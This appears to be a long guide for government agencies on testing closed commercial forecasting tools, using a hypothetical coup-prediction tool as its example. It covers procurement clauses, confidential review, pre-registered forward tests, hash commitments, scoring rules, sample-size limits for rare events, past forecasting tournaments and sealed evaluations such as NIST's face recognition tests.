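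Many software licences prohibit customers from disclosing benchmark results without the seller's written consent. Engineers call such a term a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin whose 1983 comparison of database programs made Oracle's product look slow. Oracle later barred its customers from publishing benchmarks, and other companies copied the term. The clause suppresses careful tests as well as careless ones, though vendors have a reasonable concern that a tester will configure a product badly and publish a misleading figure. In 2003 a New York court found one version of the ban deceptive and stopped Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from using it. The ruling didn't outlaw such clauses generally, so an agency should look for one in the standard licence and strike it out. If the vendor is worried about sloppy tests,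 the contract can give it two weeks to point out errors.

A frozen version is one that the vendor leaves unchanged until the test ends. Without one, an agency might spend a year testing a tool that no longer exists by the time the results arrive. Vendors dislike freezing a product because customers then miss improvements. The solution is to run both versions in parallel, using the frozen one to produce forecasts for the test while analysts work with the newer one. The agency must then remember that its evidence is about the older version.

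The contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes to the threshold for issuing a flag and to the data sources, as well as to the code. Raising the coup tool's threshold takes a vendor a few seconds and can halve the number of flags.

The contract should also name every model the vendor gets from another company, with its version. If the coup tool sends news reports to a commercial language model, a change by that model's developer can alter the forecasts even if the vendor's own code stays the same. The vendor may not know about the change, so it needs a matching promise from its supplier to report changes.

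Rare events make it hard to tie payment to test results fairly. Suppose the agency pays a bonus in any year when the coup tool catches at least 90% of attempts. With four attempts a year, the tool has to catch all four. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% does that only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so a vendor that kept its promise would lose the bonus about one year in three. A tool with a sensitivity of 60% would still qualify about one year in eight. If the agency instead waits for 20 attempts, which takes five years at that rate, and requires the tool to catch at least 16, the better tool qualifies about 96% of the time and the worse one about 5%. The bonus should also depend on a minimum precision, as the rewritten claim does. In the meantime, the agency can tie ordinary payments to duties it can check each quarter, such as delivering all 160 forecasts on time.

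### What M-25-22 requires

Several of these clauses already appear in US federal policy. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget also known as M-25-22, sets out what agencies' AI contracts should contain. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts renewed since then.

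| Clause | Position under M-25-22 |
|---|---|
| Access and time for the agency's own tests | Required, though the agency may let the vendor do the testing |
| Test data hidden from the vendor | Agencies must use data they have defined, and the vendor should not have access to it |
| Sharing of results | A contract must not stop an agency from disclosing them internally |
| Control over new versions | Encouraged, including a return to the old version if the new one falls short |
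| Notice of new features | Agencies should consider it |
| Names of subcontractors | Suggested as one criterion for comparing bids |
| Payment tied to performance | Encouraged |

Agencies must also test products before awarding a contract "to the greatest extent practicable". Another mandatory term permanently bars vendors from using an agency's non-public data, or the outputs it receives, to train commercial AI unless the agency explicitly consents. This mainly protects government data, but it also protects later tests. If an agency sends the coup tool 50 carefully researched past cases and the vendor trains the next version on them, those cases can't serve as a fair test again.

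The memo's main weakness is the exception in the first row. When the vendor does the testing, the agency must watch closely and get results detailed enough for someone to verify or reproduce, but only "if practicable". Vendors of closed tools will say that this is not practicable.

M-25-22 replaced a Biden-era memo and appears to be still in force. OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026) records that a national contact point added M-25-22 to the OECD's database of AI policies on 6 May 2026. That is fairly weak evidence that the memo still applies in December, so a contracting officer should confirm its status.

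The memo doesn't bind many buyers of closed predictive tools, because Vought exempted the intelligence agencies and any AI that forms part of a national security system. A State Department office that plans evacuations might have to follow the rules when it buys the coup tool, but the department's intelligence bureau, which might use the same tool to brief the Secretary of State, would be exempt. An exempt agency can still copy the clauses into its contracts.

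### Trade secrets, security and cost

Vendors have serious objections to opening their products to inspection. A forecasting company's main asset may be its choice of data and how it combines them, and a rival that learned both could copy the product cheaply. Gizmodo quotes two comments on the Biden-era rules. The US Chamber of Commerce said the government should not request any specific training data for the models it buys, and Palantir asked for leeway to describe risks according to the context, without rigid documentation rules.

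A clean team, a small group that examines the confidential material and passes on only its conclusions, addresses much of the concern about trade secrets. Companies use clean teams when they negotiate mergers, so that sales staff don't learn a competitor's prices from a deal that might collapse. An agency's clean team should exclude anyone building a rival tool, and the contract can bar its members from working for the vendor's competitors for a year or two. Brundage and colleagues suggest that some auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

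Keeping such promises takes work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has to protect the secrets of several competing developers. It labels documents and chat channels with six levels of confidentiality, separates staff on sensitive projects and rehearses awkward questions with new employees (METR, 2026). It also warns staff about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. A government agency that handles classified material already has similar practices, though a vendor may reasonably ask whether they extend to commercial secrets.

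American courts have a stronger instrument, the protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court applied it to TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples. Prosecutors wanted to use its results against Corey Pickett, who was charged with murder. The defence asked for the source code, which the maker, Cybergenetics, said was a trade secret. The company had offered to let an expert inspect the code, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would have to accept liability of $1 million for a leak. The appeals court ordered the state to provide the code and related documents under a protective order. It reasoned that the defence could not properly challenge a new scientific method without independent review, and that the order could protect the company's interests.

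Pickett's lawyers relied on a defendant's right to a fair trial, which an agency buying software does not have. But the court's judgement that confidential review is workable, even when a small company's whole business depends on one program, is still relevant to agencies. Such a review is a large job, even though reviewers would normally concentrate on the parts that matter. TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code, and the company's founder estimated that reading all of it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

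Security is a better reason for secrecy than competition. If a government learned which newspapers the coup tool reads, it could plant reassuring stories there. That justifies keeping the list of sources from the public, and perhaps from most of the tool's users. It doesn't justify keeping the list from two cleared reviewers, who could work out how easily someone might plant such stories. (If the vendor won't show its model even to them, a neutral custodian or secure hardware may allow a test without disclosure.)

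Providing access is hardest for small companies, which can't spare an engineer for months to answer questions. If governments demanded full access from every vendor, they might end up buying only from large ones such as Palantir. An agency can avoid this by first asking for what takes little work to provide. Exporting a log of past forecasts should take a competent vendor a day or so. A code review can wait until the tool has done well in a forward test, and the agency can pay for the review. If a small vendor says it can't produce its past forecasts, it can't have checked their accuracy either.

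### Terms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators

Two large AI developers have recently let outside evaluators work inside their offices, on terms that are useful precedents for confidential testing. The developers and evaluators had to agree on what the evaluators could see, what the company could delete from their reports and how soon they could publish. The evaluators mostly study whether AI models behave safely, and they do not test forecasts of coups.

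Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access" in October 2026. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The METR team has six people and can publish its conclusions without a company veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

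In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced agreements with four organisations in November 2026. Two of them, Transluce and Apollo Research, have published their terms in some detail. Transluce has six weeks and Apollo Research has four months.

| | METR at Anthropic (November report) | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can have removed | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
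| Further limits on publication | None reported | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from talks with employees, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the evaluator can tell readers | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Whether redactions affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |

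The terms for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and those for Apollo Research from a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI also wants time before publication. Its principles for outside assessors include a period to fix what the assessors find, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), and its November protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense when a report reveals a weakness that hackers could use, but less sense when it shows that a tool catches half as many coups as its vendor claimed, since officials may be relying on the tool in the meantime.

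Readers know that evidence is missing from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because METR had negotiated the right to tell them. The report examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the full report. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote on 4 December that the omitted material could help other AI developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

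Critics think OpenAI's terms are too narrow. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Researchers at Nightingale have since warned that the limits could leave Apollo Research without a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited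 Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI and depends on its goodwill for access. A government agency is a paying customer and can ask for more. It should secure the same right to disclose every redaction and refused request, and adopt Apollo Research's rule that a vendor can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and an agency also needs someone to receive the complete findings. The official who decides whether to evacuate the embassy should get the unredacted report, or at least a briefing from someone who has read it. Vendors can reasonably ask for redactions in copies that leave the agency, and for a short period to correct factual errors. The contract should state that period in days, because a vendor with no deadline has an incentive to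 delay a bad result.

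## Running a pre-registered test on future events

An agency can run a forward test once its contract gives it testing rights and a frozen version of the tool. Vendors can't train a model on events that haven't happened yet, so a forward test removes most of the leakage that inflates back-tests. But either side could still wait for the results and then pick the definition or scoring method that suits it. Pre-registration prevents this, or at least makes it visible, because the agency fixes and time-stamps the questions, the scoring and the pass mark before any results exist.

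Choosing which result to report after seeing them all can make a model look much better. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts get that many. When researchers used the same data to predict how many re-posts each post would get, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. Someone who had tried both could publish only the first figure.

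### Writing the plan and keeping to it

A test of the coup tool needs a referee, an outside body with no stake in the sale, such as a university research centre. One quarter of the test could run like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The agency lodges its plan with the referee, who time-stamps it |
| 15 March | The vendor freezes the tool and records the version |
| 31 March | The vendor delivers a probability for each of the 160 countries, and the agency delivers the baseline forecasts |
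| 1 April to 30 June | The quarter runs |
| 29 August | The referee saves a copy of Powell and Thyne's list, and a panel that hasn't seen the forecasts settles disputed cases |
| September | The referee scores every forecast and sends the results to everyone named in the plan |

The agency should write the questions itself. Asking about all 160 countries every quarter stops anyone from choosing the easy ones, but easy cases can still dominate the score. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) describes a model of civil conflict that reached an AUC of 0.98 on months not used to fit it. Those months contained 286 country-months of conflict, but only four conflicts began in them. The model gave Senegal a 26% chance of conflict in the month its conflict started and Nigeria 11%, but it gave Libya and Syria less than 0.05%. Wars usually continue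 from one month to the next, so a model can score very well without predicting any new ones. The plan should therefore score new outbreaks separately.

The baselines also have to be ready in advance. The base rate must come from earlier years, since nobody knows this year's yet, and a public statistical model will be harder to beat. The agency could also ask a group of its own analysts to forecast the same questions. MITRE's *Improving Intelligence Analysis Adopting the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2023) recommends forecasting platforms that pool many people's estimates as a practical way to make such judgements more rigorous. (MITRE is a nonprofit that does research for the US government.)

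An agency can't see whether a vendor has updated a tool that runs on the vendor's servers. To check for changes, the agency can save a set of inputs, resend them each month and compare the answers. If the tool normally gives identical answers to identical inputs, any difference means something has changed.

Hofman and colleagues offer a short, two-part template that an agency could adapt. In the first part, completed before training a model, researchers state what they want to predict, what data and baselines they will use, and how they will measure success. In the second, completed just before the test, they describe the finished model, say whether anyone has already seen the test data, and list what has changed since the first part. For a closed tool, the agency could complete the first part and the vendor the second, which doesn't require any code.

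Hofman and colleagues tried the template on six doctoral students. In a 90-minute session, each student filled in both parts, built a model that predicted depression in teenagers from a survey, and answered questions about the procedure. Several planned to try a few methods and had to be reminded to commit to one. Five of the six saw clear value in the procedure. But when asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, half described going back to the test data in ways that could have undermined the result if they didn't report it fully. The trial shows how easily well-meaning people can depart from the procedure, and a vendor with a sale at stake has more reason to do so. With only six students from one university, the trial can't show that pre-registration makes published figures more accurate.

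Registries such as OSF and AsPredicted time-stamp a plan for free and can keep it private until the test ends. *Registering Theory-Based Predictions in Political Science* proposes that scholars post their predictions on such a site before the outcomes occur, as part of publishing a study. An agency with a classified plan could file it with its inspector general or any other office that has no part in the purchase.

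The final report should include every forecast, late delivery and departure from the plan. It should also be shared with other buyers, because the vendor will advertise any test the tool passes. If five agencies each run a test that a useless tool has a 5% chance of passing, the tool has a 23% chance of passing at least one.

### Committing to a secret forecast with a hash

A vendor may not want to hand over forecasts that other customers pay for. The agency may also want to keep them from its staff during the test, because acting on a warning can change the outcome. A cryptographic hash lets the vendor commit to a forecast without showing it.

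A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. On 31 March the vendor hashes its file of 160 probabilities and sends the referee only the 64 characters. After the quarter ends, the vendor hands over the file and the referee hashes it again. If the strings match, the file is the one the vendor hashed in March.

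The vendor has to add a long random string to the file before hashing it, so that the agency can't work out the forecast by guessing. Without the string, if the file held only a whole-number percentage for Chad, the agency could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The vendor reveals the string along with the forecast.

A hash proves that a file existed in March, but not that it was the only one. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a vendor could hash a file for each set, wait for the outcomes and reveal the one with a perfect score. A vendor could also hash each forecast separately and reveal only the correct ones.

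People can be misled this way without any cryptography. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) recounts that the Chinese government successfully predicted a large earthquake at Haicheng in the 1970s, when the official view was that the "broad masses" could predict earthquakes. No one predicted the 1976 earthquake that killed a quarter of a million people. In the late 1990s China had more than 30 widely publicised earthquake warnings, none of them accurate. Someone who had heard only about Haicheng would have thought the method worked.

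The plan can close the loophole by allowing only one file per quarter, covering all 160 countries, with one hash. If the vendor doesn't reveal the file by the deadline, the referee gives the vendor the worst possible score for that quarter. The vendor should also post the hash publicly under its own name, so that it can't lodge different forecasts with different customers and later point to the best.

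### The Brier score and the skill score

The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, can be written as a formula:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters do best on this score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster thinks the probability is p but states f, they should expect a score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². They can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when f equals p, so exaggerating or hedging worsens their expected score.

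For rare events, almost any forecaster gets a Brier score that looks excellent. With four coup attempts in 640 country-quarters, someone who gives every country the base rate of 0.625% scores 0.00625 × 0.99375, or about 0.0062. A tool that scores 0.01 is therefore worse than a person who can't tell one country from another. The skill score makes the comparison explicit:

Skill score = 1 − (tool's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

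The score is positive if the tool beats the baseline and negative if it does worse. The table applies this score to the brochure's tool, which flags about 67 country-quarters a year and catches 3.6 of the 4 attempts.

| Forecast | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for every country | 0.00621 | 0% |
| 25% for flagged countries, 0% for the others | 0.01000 | −61% |
| 5.4% for flagged countries, 0.07% for the others | 0.00595 | 4% |

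The last two rows have the same flags and differ only in their probabilities. Overconfidence alone can make a slightly useful forecast much worse than the base rate. An agency can often correct this by replacing the tool's probabilities with the rates it observed in earlier quarters, as long as the plan specifies this in advance.

The tool catches 90% of coup attempts but has a skill score of only 4%. Even a country it flags has only a 5.4% chance of an attempt, so nearly all the uncertainty remains. The plan should keep the separate targets for sensitivity and precision, because a single score doesn't show both how many attempts the tool catches and how many of its flags are false alarms.

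Ward and colleagues ran into the same problem when they retested a famous model of civil war that James Fearon and David Laitin had built to explain wars rather than forecast them. On 1,310 later cases, 40 of them new conflicts, the model had a Brier score of 0.03, about the same as the formula above gives for the base rate alone. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 15 of the 40 conflicts and raised 245 false alarms.

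The Brier score also barely separates small probabilities from tiny ones. If a coup happens after a forecast of 0.6%, the squared gap is 0.988. After a forecast of 0.04%, roughly what Ward's model gave Libya, it is 0.999. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the two forecasts more clearly, at −5.1 and −7.8. A forecast of 0% for an event that then happened would score minus infinity, so a plan that uses this score should set a minimum probability, such as 0.01%.

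### Choices that change the winner

Seemingly minor decisions in the plan can also determine which tool performs best. One is whether the vendor may retrain its model during the test. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, compared three models for forecasting daily particle pollution at 425 European monitoring stations. They followed two standard procedures, training each model once in the first and retraining it every month in the second. The best model differed between the two procedures at 35% of the European stations and at 32% of 365 American ones. With nine models instead of three, it differed at 60% of the European stations. Moving the monthly retraining date by fifteen days changed the best model at only about 5% of the European stations.

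The reversals were most common where the models performed similarly, so picking the wrong one would often have made little difference. Pollution is also a very different subject from coups. Still, the result is another reason to run the updated version of a tool alongside the frozen one.

The answer key can affect a test's result as much as the forecasts do. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, studied software that extracts facts from documents, such as who works for whom. For each of two methods, they measured the gap in results between facts stated in one sentence and facts spread over several. Under the original answer key, the first method had a clearly larger gap. Under a revised key, which restored correct answers the original had missed, its gap was slightly smaller, though the difference was too small to be conclusive. Neither method's answers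 had changed. Across the audit they found 13 reversals, 10 of which came from changing how the software set its threshold for accepting an answer. Replacing Powell and Thyne's list with the Cline Center's, or letting the vendor reset the threshold after each quarter, could have a similar effect on the test of the coup tool.

An agency might also use a language model to build the answer key, by having it read thousands of news reports and decide which describe a mutiny. Whoever writes the instructions could then adjust them until the tool's results looked good. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the instructions and settings together with a list of eligible models, then using the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody can tune instructions to a model that doesn't exist yet,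 and the wait for an eligible model averaged about two weeks in the period they studied.

They tested this on two questions where they knew the right answer, using 20 models and 11 sets of instructions and settings. The first question was how many scientific reviews from 2020 were written by a machine, which they took to be none. The second was whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days, which was true about half the time. When a setup produced a false finding on one model, that finding disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the first question and 32 of 44 for the second. In the part of the test they had pre-registered, 6 of 7 false findings disappeared.

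Thomas and colleagues counted a false finding on the diet question whenever a model picked the second day for at least 53 of 100 people. A coin would do that about 31% of the time, so about 69% of lucky results would disappear on a second try anyway. The protocol removed 73%, which is only slightly more. It seems to be a good defence against someone who keeps trying until they get lucky, but there is less evidence that it would stop instructions that bias every model the same way.

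### How long the test has to run

If the coup tool catches all four attempts in its first year, the result is still barely compatible with a tool that misses most coups, because a tool with a true sensitivity of only 40% would catch all four about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). The exact 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 40% to 100%. After n hits and no misses, the lower end of the interval is the s that satisfies sⁿ = 0.025.

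| Hits in a row | 95% lower bound on sensitivity | Years needed at four attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 1 |
| 8 | 63% | 2 |
| 12 | 74% | 3 |
| 17 | 80% | just over 4 |
| 36 | 90% | 9 |

The agreed claim was that the tool flags at least 90% of coup attempts. Demonstrating this at this level of confidence would take nine years without a single miss, and a tool that catches 90% of attempts would almost certainly miss one in that time. It would have only a 17% chance of catching even 17 in a row. If the plan allows one miss, the tool needs to catch 25 attempts out of 26 to put the lower confidence bound on its sensitivity at 80%, which would take six and a half years. For a tool with 90% sensitivity to have an 80% chance of showing that its sensitivity is above 80%, the test would need around 110 attempts, or more than 25 years.

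A bad tool can fail much sooner. The claim also requires at least 20% of flags to be right, and the tool in the brochure raises about 67 flags a year. If 4 of the 67 are right, the agency can stop the test, because a tool that met the 20% target would do that badly only about once in 800 tries. (That treats the flags as independent. Flags for the same country in successive quarters are not quite, so the true odds are less extreme.)

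The plan should therefore allow for three results (pass, fail and undecided) and specify when the agency will check them. An agency that checks the accumulating results four times, each time applying a rule with a 5% error rate, will wrongly reject about 13% of good tools. Statisticians have stricter rules for early checks that keep the total error rate at 5%. After a year, the result for a promising coup tool will usually be "undecided", and the agency may have to decide whether to use it without a clear pass or fail.

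### Ways to get more events

The quickest way to lengthen the test is to score time-stamped forecasts that an earlier customer kept. This amounts to a forward test that has already run, as long as the agency writes its scoring plan before it opens the files and the old versions of the tool resemble the one on sale.

Another option is to test the tool on a more common event with similar causes. If mutinies happen five times as often as coup attempts, a year supplies about 20 of them. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, considered this approach when the Defense Department asked whether models could anticipate catastrophic terrorist attacks. It concluded that nobody can check a model's predictions of a kind of event that has never happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". The only way forward it saw was to treat the rare event as the extreme end of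 a range of smaller ones. A model should predict small events often enough for someone to check it, and should come with an explanation of how the frequency of small events relates to that of large ones and reasons for thinking that both have the same causes.

JASON tried this on terrorism. Deaths per attack between 1968 and 2006 roughly followed a power law, in which an attack with ten times as many deaths was about 240 times less likely. Extending the curve gave about a 7% chance of another attack on the scale of September 2001 somewhere in the world within a decade. JASON also gave reasons to distrust this estimate, which assumed that attacks would keep happening at the same rate and that no separate process, such as terrorists getting a nuclear weapon, could produce enormous attacks more often than the curve implied. No one could detect such a process from data on small attacks.

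Coups are a less extreme case, because hundreds have happened and an agency that waits long enough can test forecasts of them directly. JASON's objection still applies in full to some coups, such as one in a nuclear-armed state, where success elsewhere may not carry over. A tool that predicts mutinies well might also fail to predict ordinary coups, because soldiers complain publicly about pay while people planning coups have every reason to keep quiet. The agency should at least check in past data whether the countries with the most mutinies also have the most coup attempts, and it should treat a good score on mutinies as a reason to continue the test rather than as a pass.

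Adding more places helps when events are local. A tool that forecasts riots by city can be tested on hundreds of cases a month. Adding places doesn't help much with coups, since 160 countries already cover most of the world. In both cases, the events also need to be fairly independent. If one coup encourages the next in a neighbouring country, a tool that flags the whole region can catch four attempts with one good guess. Seventeen hits in related pairs might count as only about nine independent ones, which lowers the bound from 80% to 66%.

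Shorter horizons are the least useful of these for coups. Monthly forecasts would give 1,920 country-months a year instead of 640 country-quarters, but still only four coup attempts. The agency would learn about false alarms sooner, but it would learn about sensitivity hardly any faster. It would also have to assume that a tool that does well one month ahead also does well three months ahead, even though the signs may be much clearer a month before a coup.

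### ACE, EMBERS and VIEWS

Governments and academics have run large forward tests of political forecasts, mostly on events much more common than coups. The best known is Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, held from 2011 to 2015. Five academic teams submitted daily probabilities on questions such as whether a country would leave the eurozone. IARPA wrote about 500 questions, determined their outcomes and scored the forecasts, while the teams could use any method. It set targets in advance for improvement over the average forecast of a control group, rising from 20% in the first year to 50% in the fourth.

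The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). IARPA then dropped the other teams. Ward and colleagues noted in 2013 that the project was also well ahead of the government's internal prediction markets. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in *Comparing Top Forecasters and Domain Experts* (2022) and thought much of this lead came from better ways of combining forecasts rather than from better forecasters.

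ACE is a useful example for a buyer of closed tools because IARPA didn't need to know how any team reached its answers. But IARPA avoided questions whose answer was almost certainly yes or almost certainly no, because it would have learned little from them. A method that does well on the questions IARPA did ask may still do badly on events with a 0.6% base rate.

IARPA also paid for EMBERS, a system that forecast protests, strikes and other unrest in ten Latin American countries from news, social media, food prices and other public data. EMBERS sent its alerts to IARPA and MITRE before the events. MITRE's analysts compiled a monthly answer key from the countries' main newspapers and scored the alerts independently of the system's developers. Each alert named a date, a city, the kind of people who would protest and the type of event, and could earn up to one point for each. Muthiah, Butler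 and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, report the results against IARPA's targets:

| Measure | Target, month 12 | Result | Target, month 24 | Result | Target, month 36 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 1 | 3.89 | 3 | 7.54 | 7 | 9.76 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 3.0 | 2.57 | 3.25 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 79% |
| Precision | 50% | 59% | 65% | 94% | 80% | 87% |

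EMBERS met all its targets except the quality target, which it missed every time, and the last sensitivity target, which it missed by one point. This is strong evidence, because the targets were set in advance and someone else did the scoring. But the scoring rules were generous. An alert counted if it arrived before newspapers reported the event, even if the event had already happened, and alerts were paired with events in whatever way gave the highest total quality.

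The ten countries had hundreds of protests a month, so a forecaster who knew only each city's history would often have been right. That makes the comparison with a baseline more informative than the 87%. In 2013 EMBERS produced almost twice as many perfect alerts, with all four details right, as a model based on past rates. Some of that advantage probably came from reading announcements. During the mass protests in Brazil in June 2013, about 68% of its alerts came from the part of the system that looks for calls to protest. EMBERS missed the start of that wave but then forecast its growth. Protesters want people to know where to turn up, so this success is weak evidence that it could forecast coups.

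VIEWS, a conflict forecasting project based in Sweden and Norway, has run competitions for academic teams. In the first, teams forecast how the number of deaths from armed conflict would change each month from October 2020 to March 2021, both in African countries and in small squares of a map grid. They submitted their forecasts before the period began, and a scoring committee independent of the organisers and the teams judged the entries. Paola Vesco and colleagues report in *United They Stand* (2022) that a simple combination of the models did better than the average individual model.

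The organisers had designed a new score that took account of whether a forecast got the direction of change right. On that score, a model that always predicted no change beat every entry. Johannes Bracher and colleagues explained why in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023). Forecasters could often score better by predicting less change than they expected, so the score lacked the honesty property of the Brier score. Someone who read the ranking without knowing this might have concluded that the models were useless. An agency that wants to use an unusual score should first test it on invented forecasts to see whether honest forecasts score best.

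The project's second challenge asked for the probability of each possible death toll for July 2024 to June 2025. It scored forecasts with an established measure equivalent to adding up Brier scores over every possible death-toll threshold. Håvard Hegre and colleagues published the models and rules in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), intending the paper to work like a pre-registered plan.

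### Metaculus's bots and professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular contest between AI bots and people with strong forecasting records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots in the summer 2026 round by an average of 0.26 points per question. Metaculus bases its points on the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, 0.26 points is about the difference between assigning the right answer a probability of 50.1% and assigning it 50%.

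| Round | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the two teams were equal. The margin of error, inferred from the p-value, was about six points either way, so either team could have been somewhat better. The improvement since 2025 is much larger than that margin. In the second quarter of that year, the bots' 20-point deficit was like giving the right answer a 41% probability when the professionals gave it 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar trend in another contest.

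The results depended heavily on which bots were chosen. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A vendor that says its tool "uses AI, which now matches the best forecasters" could be selling a tool that performs about as well as the average bot.

These results also give agencies a new baseline. An agency can choose a few bots with good records on earlier questions, run them on the same 160 countries every quarter and submit their forecasts to the referee alongside the vendor's. The bots may be poor at predicting coups, since most of the contest's questions are about more common events. But if the closed tool can't beat them, the agency has little reason to pay for it.

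## Sealed evaluation: testing without revealing the model or the test data

A forward test needs only the tool's forecasts, so a vendor can take part without handing over any software. Forecasts alone aren't enough when the tool has to be tested on secret data. The agency may want to know whether the coup tool would do better with classified embassy cables added to its news feed, or whether a tool that identifies couriers would have found 50 people the agency later confirmed were couriers. It can't send the vendor those cables or files. Even unclassified cases stop being a useful test once the vendor can train on them. The vendor won't give the agency a copy of the model either, because its business depends on it.

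In a sealed evaluation, the model's owner and the holder of the test data run a test without showing each other the model or the data. There are four main ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | Whom both sides must trust | What the result establishes | Cost | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government laboratory runs the vendor's software on hidden data | The laboratory | The score of the software the vendor submitted | High for the laboratory, low for each vendor | Submit a better version than the one on sale |
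| A neutral custodian holds the model, the data or both | The custodian | The same, on the custodian's word | Staff time for each test | Pick a custodian who wants repeat business |
| Protected hardware runs the test and signs the result | The chip's maker, and whoever has the machine | That one particular program produced the score | Low for computing, higher for engineering | Tamper with the machine |
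| The vendor supplies a zero-knowledge proof of its score | Nobody, as far as the arithmetic goes | That one fixed model produced the score | Trivial for a tiny model, very high for a large language model | Build a model that has memorised the answers |

### NIST's tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs what is probably the best established sealed evaluation of commercial AI. It tests face recognition software on verification, which means deciding whether two photos show the same person, as a passport gate does, and on identification, which means searching a database for a face. Nobody seems to run a similar programme for political forecasts.

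NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) sets out the procedure for identification:

1. The developer writes its software to fit NIST's published test plan and compiles it, which turns the code into instructions that a computer can run but a person can't easily read.
2. It runs the software on validation data and includes the output, so that NIST can check that everything works the same way on its own machines.
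3. It signs the agreement, encrypts the software and sends it in.
4. NIST runs the software on photos that the developer never sees.
5. NIST publishes all the results under the developer's name.

NIST promises not to share the software, and to use it only for the test and for fixing errors in earlier tests. The developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives the software. After that, it can't hide a bad result the way companies could when they tested several models privately on Chatbot Arena.

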